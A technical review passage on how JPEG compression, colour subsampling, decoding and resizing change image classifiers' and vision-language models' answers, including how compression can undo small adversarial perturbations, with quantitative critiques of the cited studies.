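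*JPEG Compliant Compression for Both Human and Machine, A Report* (Ye, 2025) derives a related bound for neural networks, on the change in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) instead of the distance to the boundary. Each of the 64 frequencies has a sensitivity, defined as the sum over all blocks of the squared rate at which the loss changes with that frequency's coefficient. The squared change in the loss is at most 64 times the sum, over all frequencies, of sensitivity multiplied by total squared error. The bound applies whether or not the error is random, but it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the image changes, which is reasonable only for small errors.

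A change to an image can matter to a classifier without mattering to a person. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) estimates "unsafe" directions, which change what a picture really shows, from the differences between an image and training images of other classes. It then measures how far a corruption moves the image along those directions. On ImageNet, noise, blur and compression with large Euclidean lengths were among the corruptions that scored low. This supports the usual assumption that a compressed photograph keeps its correct label. But the measure doesn't take into account the direction of a particular network's decision boundary, so a corruption that scores low may still change the network's answer.

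### Fine detail

Researchers have tried several ways to find which frequencies classifiers need. DeepN-JPEG (2018) treated a frequency as important if its coefficient varied a lot. GRACE (2019) measured how strongly a network's loss responded to each frequency and colour channel. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (Zheng, Salamah and colleagues, 2026) used training to set the quantization steps.

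Researchers kept the classifiers fixed and replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation, so that a training algorithm could adjust the rounding steps gradually. The algorithm minimised the classifier's loss plus a penalty for file size. For three networks that identify bird species, the resulting tables of steps generally had smaller steps at high frequencies and larger steps at low frequencies than default JPEG at the same file size. The networks did better when JPEG preserved fine detail and stored coarse patterns less precisely, the opposite of what its designers chose for human viewers.

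At equal file size, the learned tables raised accuracy by up to 11.6 percentage points on the bird photographs but by at most 2.2 points on ImageNet, probably because telling similar birds apart depends more on fine detail than telling a bird from a bus. Tables tuned for one network also beat default JPEG on other networks in most cases, so the reliance on fine detail is not specific to one network.

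These tables are only indirect evidence of what classifiers rely on, because they were also trained to save space. Coarse patterns usually have large coefficients, which take up many bits, so the space saved can justify enlarging their steps even if the classifier is quite sensitive to them. Ye's method weights errors directly by sensitivity, but it improved AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet by only a little over 0.8% at about 0.6 bits per pixel, a fortieth of the uncompressed size. Default JPEG at a similar size lowers VGG-16's accuracy by more than 3.5%.

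### Colour detail

Unlike rounding, colour subsampling may not depend on the quality setting. Some encoders subsample even at quality 100, which removes any colour pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, no matter how fine the rounding steps are.

Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*. They optimised the pixels of a picture so that adding it to the prompt of a language model that also accepts images made the model better at text tasks such as arithmetic. They then altered the image files and measured the change in the model's average accuracy over five tasks, in percentage points.

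| Change to the image file | Qwen3.5-0.8B | LFM2-VL-1.6B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour subsampling alone | −4.3 | −4.5 | −33.9 |
| JPEG at quality 95, with subsampling | −5.2 | −4.2 | −34.0 |
| JPEG at quality 95, without subsampling | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| JPEG at quality 75, with subsampling | −15.2 | −7.4 | −34.3 |
| JPEG at quality 75, without subsampling | +0.4 | 0.0 | −2.1 |

At quality 95, subsampling accounts for nearly all of the accuracy loss. Converting the colours without subsampling them changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. At quality 75, Qwen3.5-0.8B lost far more accuracy than it did from subsampling alone, although rounding without subsampling did no harm. Rounding and subsampling evidently make each other's effects worse in that model.

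The models also differed in how much they depended on colour detail. When Chudoba and colleagues blended three parts of the subsampled image with one part of the original, the first two models lost at most 1.8 points, while Qwen2-VL-2B lost 18.1. Averaging colours only over horizontal pairs of pixels barely affected the first two models, but Qwen2-VL-2B still lost 33.5 points.

The optimisation covered these pictures with fine structure and moved three quarters of their pixel values by more than 8 grey levels, so much of the information that the models used may have been in the colour detail that subsampling removes. Ordinary photographs contain far less of this detail, and many have already lost some to an earlier JPEG compression. The results show that subsampling can do nearly all the damage, but they don't establish its share of the damage to a typical photograph. Zheng, Salamah and colleagues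 avoided subsampling in their experiments with ordinary photographs because of an earlier finding that it typically gives classifiers a worse trade-off between file size and accuracy.

### Error that pushes towards the boundary

Franceschi and colleagues' formula assumes noise with a mean of zero, which pushes towards the boundary as often as away from it. If compression error moves images towards the boundary by μ on average, and the variation around that average is roughly normal, the flip probability becomes

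Φ(−(r − μ)/s).

A small μ can greatly change the flip probability. For a 224 by 224 image at distance 0.1 from a flat boundary, an error with s = 0.034, length 13 and μ = 0 has a 0.16% chance of flipping the answer. With μ = 0.05, which is only 0.4% of the error's length, the chance rises to 7%. With μ = −0.05, it falls to about one in 200,000.

A photograph's score for its predicted class is high partly because the photograph contains patterns that count in favour of that class. Deleting one of these patterns lowers the score, which is a reason to expect JPEG to push the photograph towards the boundary. In the worked row, JPEG deleted the coefficients −17, 9 and −6. If a linear classifier gives them weights of −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, they contribute 1.7 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.2 to the score, and compression removes all of it. Random noise would be as likely to raise the score as to lower it. However,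 deleting a pattern that counts against the predicted class raises the score, so the average push depends on which patterns the classifier uses and which ones JPEG deletes.

Errors in different parts of an image can also be correlated. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 blocks. If the image is a uniform grey, every block has the same first coefficient and therefore the same rounding error. At quality 25 the step for this coefficient is 32, so the error can be as large as 16, which makes every pixel 2 grey levels lighter or every pixel 2 grey levels darker. Nobody would notice this change, but with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it moves the image a distance of 1.76 in the direction of overall brightness. If the 784 errors were independent and spread evenly over the possible range, the movement in that direction would have a standard deviation of only 0.036. Real photographs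 are not uniform, but they can contain large areas that nearly are, such as clear sky or a studio background.

Evans and colleagues found that the logit margin falls under compression. Around each of 100 correctly classified images, they sampled points up to 0.35 away along two directions, the one in which the loss rises fastest and a random one at right angles to it. They compressed these points at five quality settings from 95 down to 10. Stronger compression lowered both the average margin and the share of points that kept the correct class. A systematic push would produce this result, but random noise could too. The margin subtracts the highest rival score, and random noise tends to raise the highest of many rival scores even if it raises none of them on average. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with random noise of the same length as the compression error.

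### Could isotropic noise explain the loss at quality 25?

Evans and colleagues also compressed ImageNet photographs at quality 25 and measured the accuracy of several standard networks. ResNet-18 fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the largest possible pixel value with the root-mean-square error, was 29.4 decibels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error per input value was therefore

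σ = 10^(−29.4/20) ≈ 0.034,

or about 9 grey levels, and its length was R = 0.034 × √150,528 ≈ 13.

We used Evans and colleagues' figures and the formula for a flat boundary to make our own estimate of how close to the boundary the photographs would have to be for isotropic noise of this size to do the same damage. Compression reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points from 67.3%, so at least 18.7% of its correct answers became wrong. The true share is higher if compression also corrected some mistakes. If all correctly classified photographs were at the same distance r from the boundary, Φ(−r/σ) = 0.187 would give r/σ = 0.89 and r = 0.030. The same calculation for the other networks gives similar distances.

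| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of correct answers lost | Distance r required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 54.7% | 18.7% | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 66.3% | 17.2% | 0.033 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 70.7% | 11.7% | 0.041 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.8% | 68.7% | 12.9% | 0.039 |

A distance of 0.030, spread evenly over the image, is a fiftieth of a grey level per value. Real photographs vary in their distance from the boundary, but this doesn't relax the requirement much. A photograph more than 0.1 from the boundary would practically never flip, and one right next to a single flat boundary would flip half the time. At least 37% of ResNet-18's correctly classified photographs would therefore have to lie within 0.1. That figure could be somewhat lower if several rival classes are close to the same photograph.

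Evans and colleagues did not measure r for these networks, so the question remains open. Their PGD attack left ResNet-18 with almost no correct answers, but it moved the images by about 5, which is far too loose an upper limit on r to be useful here. Individual photographs can be close enough to an error, since Ford and colleagues found one at distance 0.024 from their panda.

Evidence from smaller images is mixed. Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within 0.1 of 46 of their 100 CIFAR-10 images, which would be close enough for isotropic noise with σ = 0.034 to have an effect. However, enlarging an image from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels makes every visible change to it seven times as long. If ImageNet classifiers responded to the same visible changes as CIFAR-10 classifiers, the 0.1 would become 0.7, and the noise would have no effect. But ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes,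 which may bring the nearest boundary closer.

If measurements put typical photographs well beyond 0.03, the structure of the error has to explain the difference. Unequal strength alone would explain only a limited increase. At quality 25, the steps for the nine coarsest brightness patterns are between 20 and 32. Rounding errors spread evenly over a step have a standard deviation of the step divided by √12. A brightness error appears in all three colour channels, which makes it √3 times as long, so the standard deviation along such a pattern is half the step. That is 10 to 16 grey levels, compared with an average of about 9 over all directions. A version of ResNet-18 that relied only on these patterns could lose 18.7% of its correct answers at a distance of up to 0.056, almost twice the distance for isotropic noise. Finer patterns have larger steps and could increase the distance further,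 but only in photographs with enough fine detail to lose.

A systematic error could cross a boundary much farther away than the one in the table. If a flat boundary is at distance 0.3, ten times the distance in the table, an error of length 13 crosses it when only 2.3% of that length points towards the boundary. For isotropic noise, the share is typically 1/√d, or 0.26%. Dziugaite and colleagues compared the compression error with a copy shuffled among the pixels, which keeps the error's length but destroys any such alignment.

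## Ordinary images whose class changes after compression or recapture

A classifier's accuracy can stay the same under compression even though many of its answers change. Suppose it labels 1,000 photographs before and after compression, with these invented results:

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 420 | 460 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

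Accuracy is 54% on both versions of the photographs, but the classifier gets 80 of them right in one version and wrong in the other, an instability of 8%. If a share b of the photographs goes from right to wrong and a share c from wrong to right, accuracy falls by b − c, while instability is b + c. A five-point loss in accuracy therefore implies an instability of at least 5%, but the true figure could be much higher.

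Instability also excludes flips between two wrong answers, such as when a classifier calls a purse "wallet" before compression and "mailbag" afterwards. Cidon and colleagues, who proposed the measure, left these cases out because it is hard to say which of two wrong answers is worse. Adding more versions of each image can raise instability but never lower it, since one disagreement is enough to make an image unstable, so a figure for five versions is not directly comparable with a figure for two.

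### Five phones and one classifier

Cidon and colleagues collected 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. They showed the pictures on a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains and mounted five phones in front of the screen: a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and cheaper models from LG, HTC and Motorola. Apps on the phones synchronised the shots with the screen. They repeated this from five angles and ended up with 68,125 photographs.

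The researchers ran the photographs through one MobileNetV2 network with fixed weights and checked the answers by hand, accepting "red wine" as well as "wine bottle" for a bottle of red wine. Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone. But for 14 to 17% of the images, the network was right about at least one phone's photograph and wrong about at least one other's.

To find the causes, they took raw files from the Samsung and the iPhone and varied one later processing step at a time. Raw files hold the sensor data before most of the phone's own processing.

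| What varied | Versions | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 100, 85, 50 | 54.0%, 54.3%, 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 53.9%, 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.4% | 9.7% |
| Software that converted the raw file | ImageMagick, Adobe Photoshop | 54.8%, 50.0% | 14.1% |

Lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 50 shrank the average file from 3.05 to 0.25 megabytes, and accuracy rose slightly. But about one photograph in 13 received a correct answer at one quality setting and a wrong answer at another, which overall accuracy does not measure.

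The last row compares only two versions, so its figures show how many answers changed in each direction. Accuracy differed by 4.8 points and instability was 14.1%, so the network was right only with the ImageMagick version for about 9.5% of the photographs and only with the Photoshop version for about 4.7%. The two programs handle colour, sharpness and noise reduction differently, so their pictures may differ more than two JPEG versions of the same picture do.

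Cidon and colleagues conclude that differences in image processing explain most of the instability between phones. The table only partly supports this, because one photograph can be unstable for several reasons, so the rows can't be added up. Another of their experiments suggests that processing plays a smaller role. When they converted raw files from both phones with ImageMagick, the instability between the phones fell by only 11.5% on average. Lenses, sensors, random noise and any processing that the phones apply before they output the raw file may account for much of the rest.

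The percentages are specific to this set-up. The phones photographed a screen instead of real objects, the pictures covered five classes, and MobileNetV2 is a small network that got more than a third of the photographs wrong. A more accurate classifier has less room for instability. If it is right on 95% of the images in each of two versions, it can be right on one version and wrong on the other for at most 10% of the images.

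### Two photographs a second apart

Even two photographs of the same scene from a single phone can receive different labels. Cidon and colleagues controlled a Galaxy S10 remotely, without moving it, and photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart. The photographs look identical, but MobileNetV2 labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Such disagreements were much rarer within one phone model than between different phone models.

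The sensor adds new random noise to every shot, so the flip-probability formula changes slightly. Suppose a noise-free picture of the scene would lie at distance r from a flat boundary. Each shot then lands on the far side with probability p = Φ(−r/σ), and two shots receive different labels with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% on the boundary, 27% at a distance of σ, 4.4% at 2σ and 0.3% at 3σ. If the noise was roughly isotropic, a noise-free picture of the bottle would probably lie within two or three σ of a boundary. But phones smooth and compress their pictures, so the noise in the finished photographs is unlikely to be isotropic.

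Cidon and colleagues did not measure r, and their results give only an upper limit on it. If two versions of a picture have different labels, the straight line between them crosses a decision boundary, so at least one version lies within half their separation of a boundary. This limit is very loose for JPEG. The compression error at quality 25 in the previous section gives a limit of about 6.5, some 200 times the distance at which isotropic noise could explain the damage. So we can't tell from the 7.6% instability how close the photographs were to a boundary.

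The classifier had low confidence on most unstable photographs, and its confidence was almost the same whether its answer was correct or incorrect. This would be expected if two classes were nearly tied, but a near tie in the scores does not show how far an image is from the boundary between the classes.

### The compression accident in ImageNet-C

Ford and colleagues found a much larger effect in the ImageNet-C benchmark. Its corrupted photographs were published as JPEG files, which added compression on top of every other corruption. They compared these files with images that they had corrupted in the same way but kept in memory without compression.

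At the strongest level of Gaussian noise, an Inception v3 network trained on images with such noise classified 57% of the images correctly when they were held in memory, but only 10% when they were read from the published files. At least 82% of its correct answers therefore became wrong, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions. In one example, the network's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

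An ordinarily trained Inception v3 lost far less accuracy on noisy images. The table gives accuracy averaged over the benchmark's five severity levels. Shot noise depends on the brightness of the image, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones.

| Corruption | Ordinary network, in memory | Ordinary network, JPEG files | Noise-trained network, in memory | Noise-trained network, JPEG files |
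|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 36.6% | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 34.3% | 67.5% | 38.8% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 34.7% | 66.4% | 37.7% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 31.1% | 43.4% | 32.9% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 19.3% | 39.4% | 29.8% |

Compressing noisy photographs removed nearly all of the benefit of training on noise. On photographs with JPEG compression alone, the noise-trained network still scored 63.6%, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary network.

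One reason is that JPEG removes much more from a noisy image than from a clean one. Colour subsampling alters a clean photograph only slightly, but isotropic noise varies from pixel to pixel. Averaging the colour part of the noise over 2 by 2 pixels produces an error about three quarters as long as the noise, before the encoder has rounded anything. For a 224 by 224 image and noise with σ = 0.1, this error has a length of about 30, more than twice the entire compression error of ordinary photographs at quality 25.

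Compression also changes the noise that remains. Neighbouring pixels now share the same colour noise, and coarse rounding deletes most of the finest noise patterns while exaggerating the few that exceed half a rounding step. A network trained on independent noise at every pixel was not trained on noise like this. It may have learned to average out independent noise, which works less well when neighbouring errors agree. The ordinary network never learned to handle noise, so it had less accuracy on noisy images to lose. If noisy images were just closer to the decision boundary and any further disturbance pushed them across, the ordinary network should also have lost much of its accuracy.

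The accident also affects comparisons between networks. On the mildest fog corruption, the ordinary network scored higher than the noise-trained one on images kept in memory (67.3% to 65.1%) but lower on the JPEG files (61.3% to 62.9%). Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, because with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images the sampling error of each score is only about 0.2 points. Ford and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including the one that introduced the benchmark, used the JPEG files. The noise scores in those studies therefore measure robustness to noise followed by compression. The CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark doesn't have this problem, because its creators stored the images uncompressed.

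### Decoders, resizing and arithmetic

The same JPEG file can give a classifier slightly different pixel values depending on which software decodes it, because some decoders reverse the cosine transform with a faster, less exact calculation.

Cidon and colleagues measured the resulting flips by sending identical JPEG files to five other phones. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones gave identical results, as did the Samsung, Google and Sony phones, but the two groups differed, with an instability of 0.64%. Digital fingerprints of the decoded images showed that the two groups produced different pixels from the same files. The instability disappeared when they repeated the test with PNG files, so differences between the phones' processors did not cause it.

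Accuracy can stay the same even when individual images change class. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, tested 13 networks on ImageNet with several image decoders. ResNet-50's accuracy was between 77.38% and 77.41% with the common libraries Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, a difference of 14 images out of 50,000. An instability of 0.64%, if it applied here, would amount to 320 images. With a fourth decoder, NVIDIA's DALI, accuracy was 78.1%.

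Resizing had a larger effect. Classifiers need images of a fixed size, so software calculates new pixels from the old ones. The nearest-neighbour method copies the closest old pixel, the bilinear method combines four pixels, and the bicubic method combines 16. Each network's accuracy varied by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points across these three methods in the Pillow and OpenCV libraries. Accuracy also differed between libraries for the same method. ResNet-50 scored 77.4% with Pillow's bilinear resizing and 78.0% with OpenCV's.

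These are differences in totals, and individual predictions may change more. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) gives the example of an image for which Inception-v3's top five predictions differ between nearest-neighbour and bilinear resizing.

*SysNoise* (2023) extends the comparison to more than 20 models and to differences inside the network. Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and then run it with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. Some chips also handle the edges of an image differently in pooling layers, which summarise small neighbourhoods of values. These differences move the decision boundary instead of altering the image, but an image close to the boundary can change class in both cases. Across all the differences tested, the largest drop in classification accuracy was 9.97%. Larger networks generally lost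 less accuracy than smaller ones of the same design.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question as input and outputs text. It has no fixed list of classes, but each question with a limited set of answers divides the space of images into regions, much as a classifier's classes do. An image can be near a boundary for one question and far from any boundary for another.

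Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on benchmark images at JPEG qualities of 70, 80 and 90 and at the default setting. In one test, the relative-depth task from the benchmark BLINK, a model must say which of two marked points in a photograph is closer to the camera. The ranking of the models on this task changed considerably with JPEG quality. On MME, a broader benchmark that relies more on recognition and knowledge, only one pair of models swapped places.

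The BLINK ranking rests on very few questions. Feng and colleagues' scores for this task are all multiples of 1/85, which implies 85 questions, so each answer is worth 1.2 percentage points. In their standard evaluation, five of the nine models answered 64 to 66 questions correctly. Two more correct answers would have moved the lowest of the five from sixth place to joint second.

Sampling error is far larger than these gaps. A score of 66 out of 85, or 77.6%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points in either direction. A paired test of the same questions before and after compression is more sensitive, because it depends only on the questions whose answers change between right and wrong. But even if all of those changes went in the same direction, the result would need six of them, a shift of 7 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. With five changes, a result this one-sided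 would still occur by chance 6.25% of the time.

Feng and colleagues describe the effect of compression as statistically significant, but they report a significance test only for a separate experiment on marker style. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from a larger collection, and the ranking changed substantially from set to set with no change in compression. The change in ranking on BLINK therefore shows that some answers changed, but not that JPEG quality favours one model over another. Ruling out ordinary variation in a model's answers would also require repeated runs on identical files. The stable ranking on MME does not prove that the answers there were stable, since gains and losses can cancel out.

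*Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on more than a million images compressed with 11 methods. JPEG compression lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score from 86.2 to 49.9 on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present, and from 73.8 to 60.6 on SEEDBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding. The study used 5,127 images for POPE and 14,232 for SEEDBench, so sampling error can't explain these losses.

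These results, however, come from extreme compression, at JPEG qualities of 1, 3, 5 and 6. At quality 6, common JPEG software rounds the average brightness of each 8 by 8 pixel block to steps of about 17 grey levels, which causes obvious damage. The assumption that compression leaves the correct answer unchanged is doubtful at such settings, especially for questions about small text.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on compressed images to try to distinguish the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliarity with such images. Fine-tuning recovered 29 of the 36 points lost on POPE but only 4 of the 13 lost on SEEDBench. Evidently, much of the information needed for POPE had survived compression, but the original model did not use it. Larger models were not consistently more resistant to compression, unlike the image classifiers in *SysNoise*.

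A model's ability to notice compression is separate from the stability of its answers. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed 20 models pairs of images and asked whether the images differed. They increased the compression until the model reliably reported a difference. GPT-4o did so at an average JPEG quality of about 60 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at about 57, compared with about 48 for 12 human participants. Twelve of the 20 models reported a difference only below quality 6.

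The models that appeared insensitive to compression may still be affected by it. Several of the smaller ones often gave incomplete or contradictory replies, which Chen and colleagues did not count as detecting a difference. More importantly, a model that reports no difference between two images may still answer another question about them differently if its top answers were nearly tied. The human result is more directly relevant to flips because it suggests that people would miss much of the compression in Cidon and colleagues' experiment, where quality never fell below 50.

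Barely visible changes from compression can create false evidence when a question is about fine visual detail. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave Gemini Flash models tools for inspecting optical illusions. Compression sometimes left a grey fringe where two coloured areas met, and the models mistook it for a real dividing line. Colour subsampling also shifted the measured colours of areas that were originally identical, so the models concluded that the areas differed. Wang and Wang give no error rates.

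## Adversarial images that compression turns back

Compression can also correct a classifier's answer. An attack that looks for the minimal perturbation stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary. A small further change, such as compression, can move the image back across. If the attack continues well past the boundary, the same small change leaves the image misclassified.

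### How much of the attack has to go

Suppose an image crosses the decision boundary after moving 0.1 in the direction of an attack. If the attack stops at 0.11, compression can return the image to its original class by undoing about 9% of the perturbation. If the attack continues to 0.2, compression has to undo half of the perturbation, and at 1.0 it has to undo 90%.

Compression also adds errors of its own, which affect both sides of a flat boundary equally. If these errors move images towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s, a natural image at distance t from the boundary crosses it with probability Φ(−t/s), and an adversarial image at the same distance on the other side crosses back with the same probability. The same encoder at the same quality setting can therefore both cause misclassifications and remove attacks. The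 effect on accuracy depends on the images in the test. Most ordinary photographs start on the correct side, so compression has more opportunities to introduce mistakes than to correct them, whereas accuracy on minimal adversarial images can hardly fall because they start on the wrong side.

These added errors alone can return at most half of the images behind a flat boundary. Undoing part of the perturbation can raise that share well above half, because it always moves the image back towards the original. This shift corresponds to μ in the formula Φ(−(r − μ)/s).

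### Perturbations of 1, 5 and 10 grey levels

Dziugaite and colleagues tested this in 2016 with OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet. They attacked every photograph in ImageNet's validation set with one FGSM step of 1, 5 or 10 grey levels per input value, saved the result as a JPEG at quality 75 and classified it again. On the clean photographs, OverFeat had an accuracy of 58% and gave its predicted label a mean probability of 0.61. The table shows its accuracy and the mean probability of that same label after the attack.

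| Attack size | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, attacked then compressed | Original label, attacked | Original label, attacked then compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 23% | 48% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 5 grey levels | 11% | 26% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 10 grey levels | 9% | 17% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Compression restored 25 of the 35 percentage points of accuracy lost to the smallest attack, but only 8 of the 49 lost to the largest. A change of one grey level had made the classifier label an agama as a "rock crab"; after compression, it chose "agama" again, with a probability of 0.96. Even the largest perturbations were barely visible to an untrained eye, so a person could not have told which photographs would be classified correctly after compression.

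In the same experiment, compressing clean photographs lowered the probability of the original label on average, though it rose in some cases. The probability changed least for photographs whose original label was very probable.

Dziugaite and colleagues suggested that natural images lie in or near a low-dimensional "data subspace", that adversarial perturbations move images out of it, and that compression projects them back towards it. However, a projection would remove any perturbation at right angles to the subspace, however large, and the larger perturbations mostly survived compression.

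Rounding is a simpler explanation, because it erases only coefficients that are small compared with its steps. At quality 75, the brightness steps in the usual tables run from 5 to about 60, and JPEG deletes a wave pattern if its coefficient is below half its step, a limit between 2.5 and 30. The cosine transform preserves length, so an attack of one grey level per value changes a typical brightness coefficient by at most about 1. In smooth parts of a photograph, the fine coefficients stay close to zero even after such an attack, so rounding sets them to zero with or without it. An attack of 10 grey levels can change a typical coefficient by up to 10, enough to push many of the coarser patterns past the limit.

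Even the smallest attack should partly survive in detailed areas, where the coefficients spread over many steps. With a step of 10, a change of 1 moves about one coefficient in ten to the next multiple of 10, but it moves that one by 10, so on average the attack on those patterns keeps its full strength. This may be one reason accuracy stopped at 48% instead of returning to 58%.

### The shuffled error

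Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance as large as the compression error would have restored the classifier's original answers. They subtracted each attacked image from its compressed version, shuffled the differences at random among the input values and added them back to the attacked image. The shuffled error contains the same numbers as the real one, so it has the same length but a different direction.

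Adding the shuffled compression error to attacked images did not restore accuracy. For attacks of one grey level, accuracy was 23% with no further treatment, 48% after real compression, and 7% after adding the shuffled error. The direction of the compression error therefore matters a great deal. This is expected if compression deletes part of the attack, because the error then contains that part with its sign reversed.

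The control is incomplete, though, because shuffling turns an error that follows edges and textures into grain spread evenly over the picture, and this grain may itself harm classification. Adding the shuffled error to clean photographs would have measured that harm, but Dziugaite and colleagues report no such test. The control also doesn't show whether compression error pushes a clean photograph towards the boundary, since a clean photograph contains no attack to delete.

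### Minimal attacks and stronger compression

DeepFool should be especially easy to undo if the distance past the boundary is what matters, because it is designed to stop at the boundary. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) tested DeepFool and FGSM on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs at JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's success rate dropped most steeply at quality 100, where rounding does very little. Das and colleagues suggest that colour subsampling, which their encoder applied at every quality, removed a perturbation that lay mainly in the colour channels. At low qualities, the attacks' success rates began to rise again, probably because compression was causing errors of its own.

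Larger perturbations require stronger compression. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with FGSM and compressed each one until the error reached a chosen size. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy. Its first column shows the typical error per input value, measured from the attacked image and converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

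| Compression error | Attack of 5 grey levels | Attack of 10 grey levels | Attack of 20 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| 7 grey levels | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| 10 grey levels | 50.2% | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| 14 grey levels | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% |
| 18 grey levels | 37.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% |

As the attack gets stronger, the error size that gives the best accuracy rises from 10 to 14 to at least 18 grey levels, and the best accuracy falls. Stronger compression removes more of a large perturbation but also more of the photograph.

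How well an attack survives compression depends on more than the length of its perturbation. A variant of FGSM that takes many small steps, with a limit of 15 grey levels, left only 1.6% of the answers correct. Compression with an error of 14 grey levels raised this to 45.2%, about as good as the best result for the one-step attack of 10 grey levels. Taking many small steps probably fits the perturbation more closely to one exact image, which makes it more effective on that image but easier to disrupt.

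The pattern is weaker in classifiers that tell photographs from AI-generated pictures. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that compression at quality 90 made three such detectors slightly more accurate on attacked images. The harm from stronger compression outweighed this gain, and the detectors still misclassified most of the attacked fakes.

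Compression did not work as a defence against attackers who plan for it. They can compress the image at every step of the attack and keep only a perturbation that survives, as *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) does at quality 80.

### Compressing before or after the attack

All of these experiments compressed the image after the attack. Evans and colleagues tried both orders on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their ResNet-18 classified 79.3% of the clean images correctly. FGSM lowered that to 23.4%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.9%. When they compressed the images before attacking them, accuracy was 8.5%.

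Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to "decision space reduction", meaning that compression shrinks the region around an image where the classifier gives the true class. An attack would then start closer to the boundary.

But the order of attack and compression would matter even if compression left every distance unchanged. An attacker who acts after compression computes the perturbation for exactly the image that the classifier receives, but if the attacker acts first, compression then alters the image. Testing whether compression makes images more vulnerable requires comparing equally strong attacks on compressed and uncompressed images, with no processing after either attack.

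The paper's figures for that comparison are inconsistent. The text gives an accuracy of 23.4% for FGSM with a step of ε = 0.03 on uncompressed images, but the main CIFAR-100 table gives 10.0% for the same step, and a later table gives 10.0% for a step of 0.06. The image quality in the main table, 30.2 decibels, fits a step of 0.03, since changing every value by 0.03 produces about 30.5 decibels and changing it by 0.06 produces about 24.4. With 10.0% as the baseline, compressing first lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points instead of 15, and the damage that compression does to clean images might account for that entire drop.

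The strength of the attacks is also uncertain. Evans and colleagues write that the limits were identical in all settings, but their listed defaults use an FGSM step of 0.01 on uncompressed images and 0.02 on compressed ones. The listed defaults for PGD are 5 steps within a limit of 2/255 on uncompressed images and 10 steps within about 5/255 on compressed ones.

Even so, PGD did less harm to compressed images in the main CIFAR-100 table. ResNet-18 got 0.01% of the uncompressed images right and 4.7% of the compressed ones, and ResNet-50 got 0.1% and 8.9%. The later table, which varies the size of the attack, shows lower accuracy after compression for FGSM at every step size. The gap narrows from 3.9 percentage points at the smallest step to 0.7 at the largest, although Evans and colleagues describe it as growing.

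Evans and colleagues' best evidence comes from six adversarially trained networks, for which they list a single limit of 8/255. Under FGSM, these networks were 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate on compressed images than on uncompressed ones. The paper does not report how much compression alone reduced their accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to greater vulnerability.

Evans and colleagues also cite the falling share of correct labels among the points they sampled around clean images. But they compressed each point after sampling it, which corresponds to an attack followed by compression, the order in which they found that compression helps. An attack on an already compressed image depends on how the classifier labels the points around that image without further compression, and they did not sample those points.

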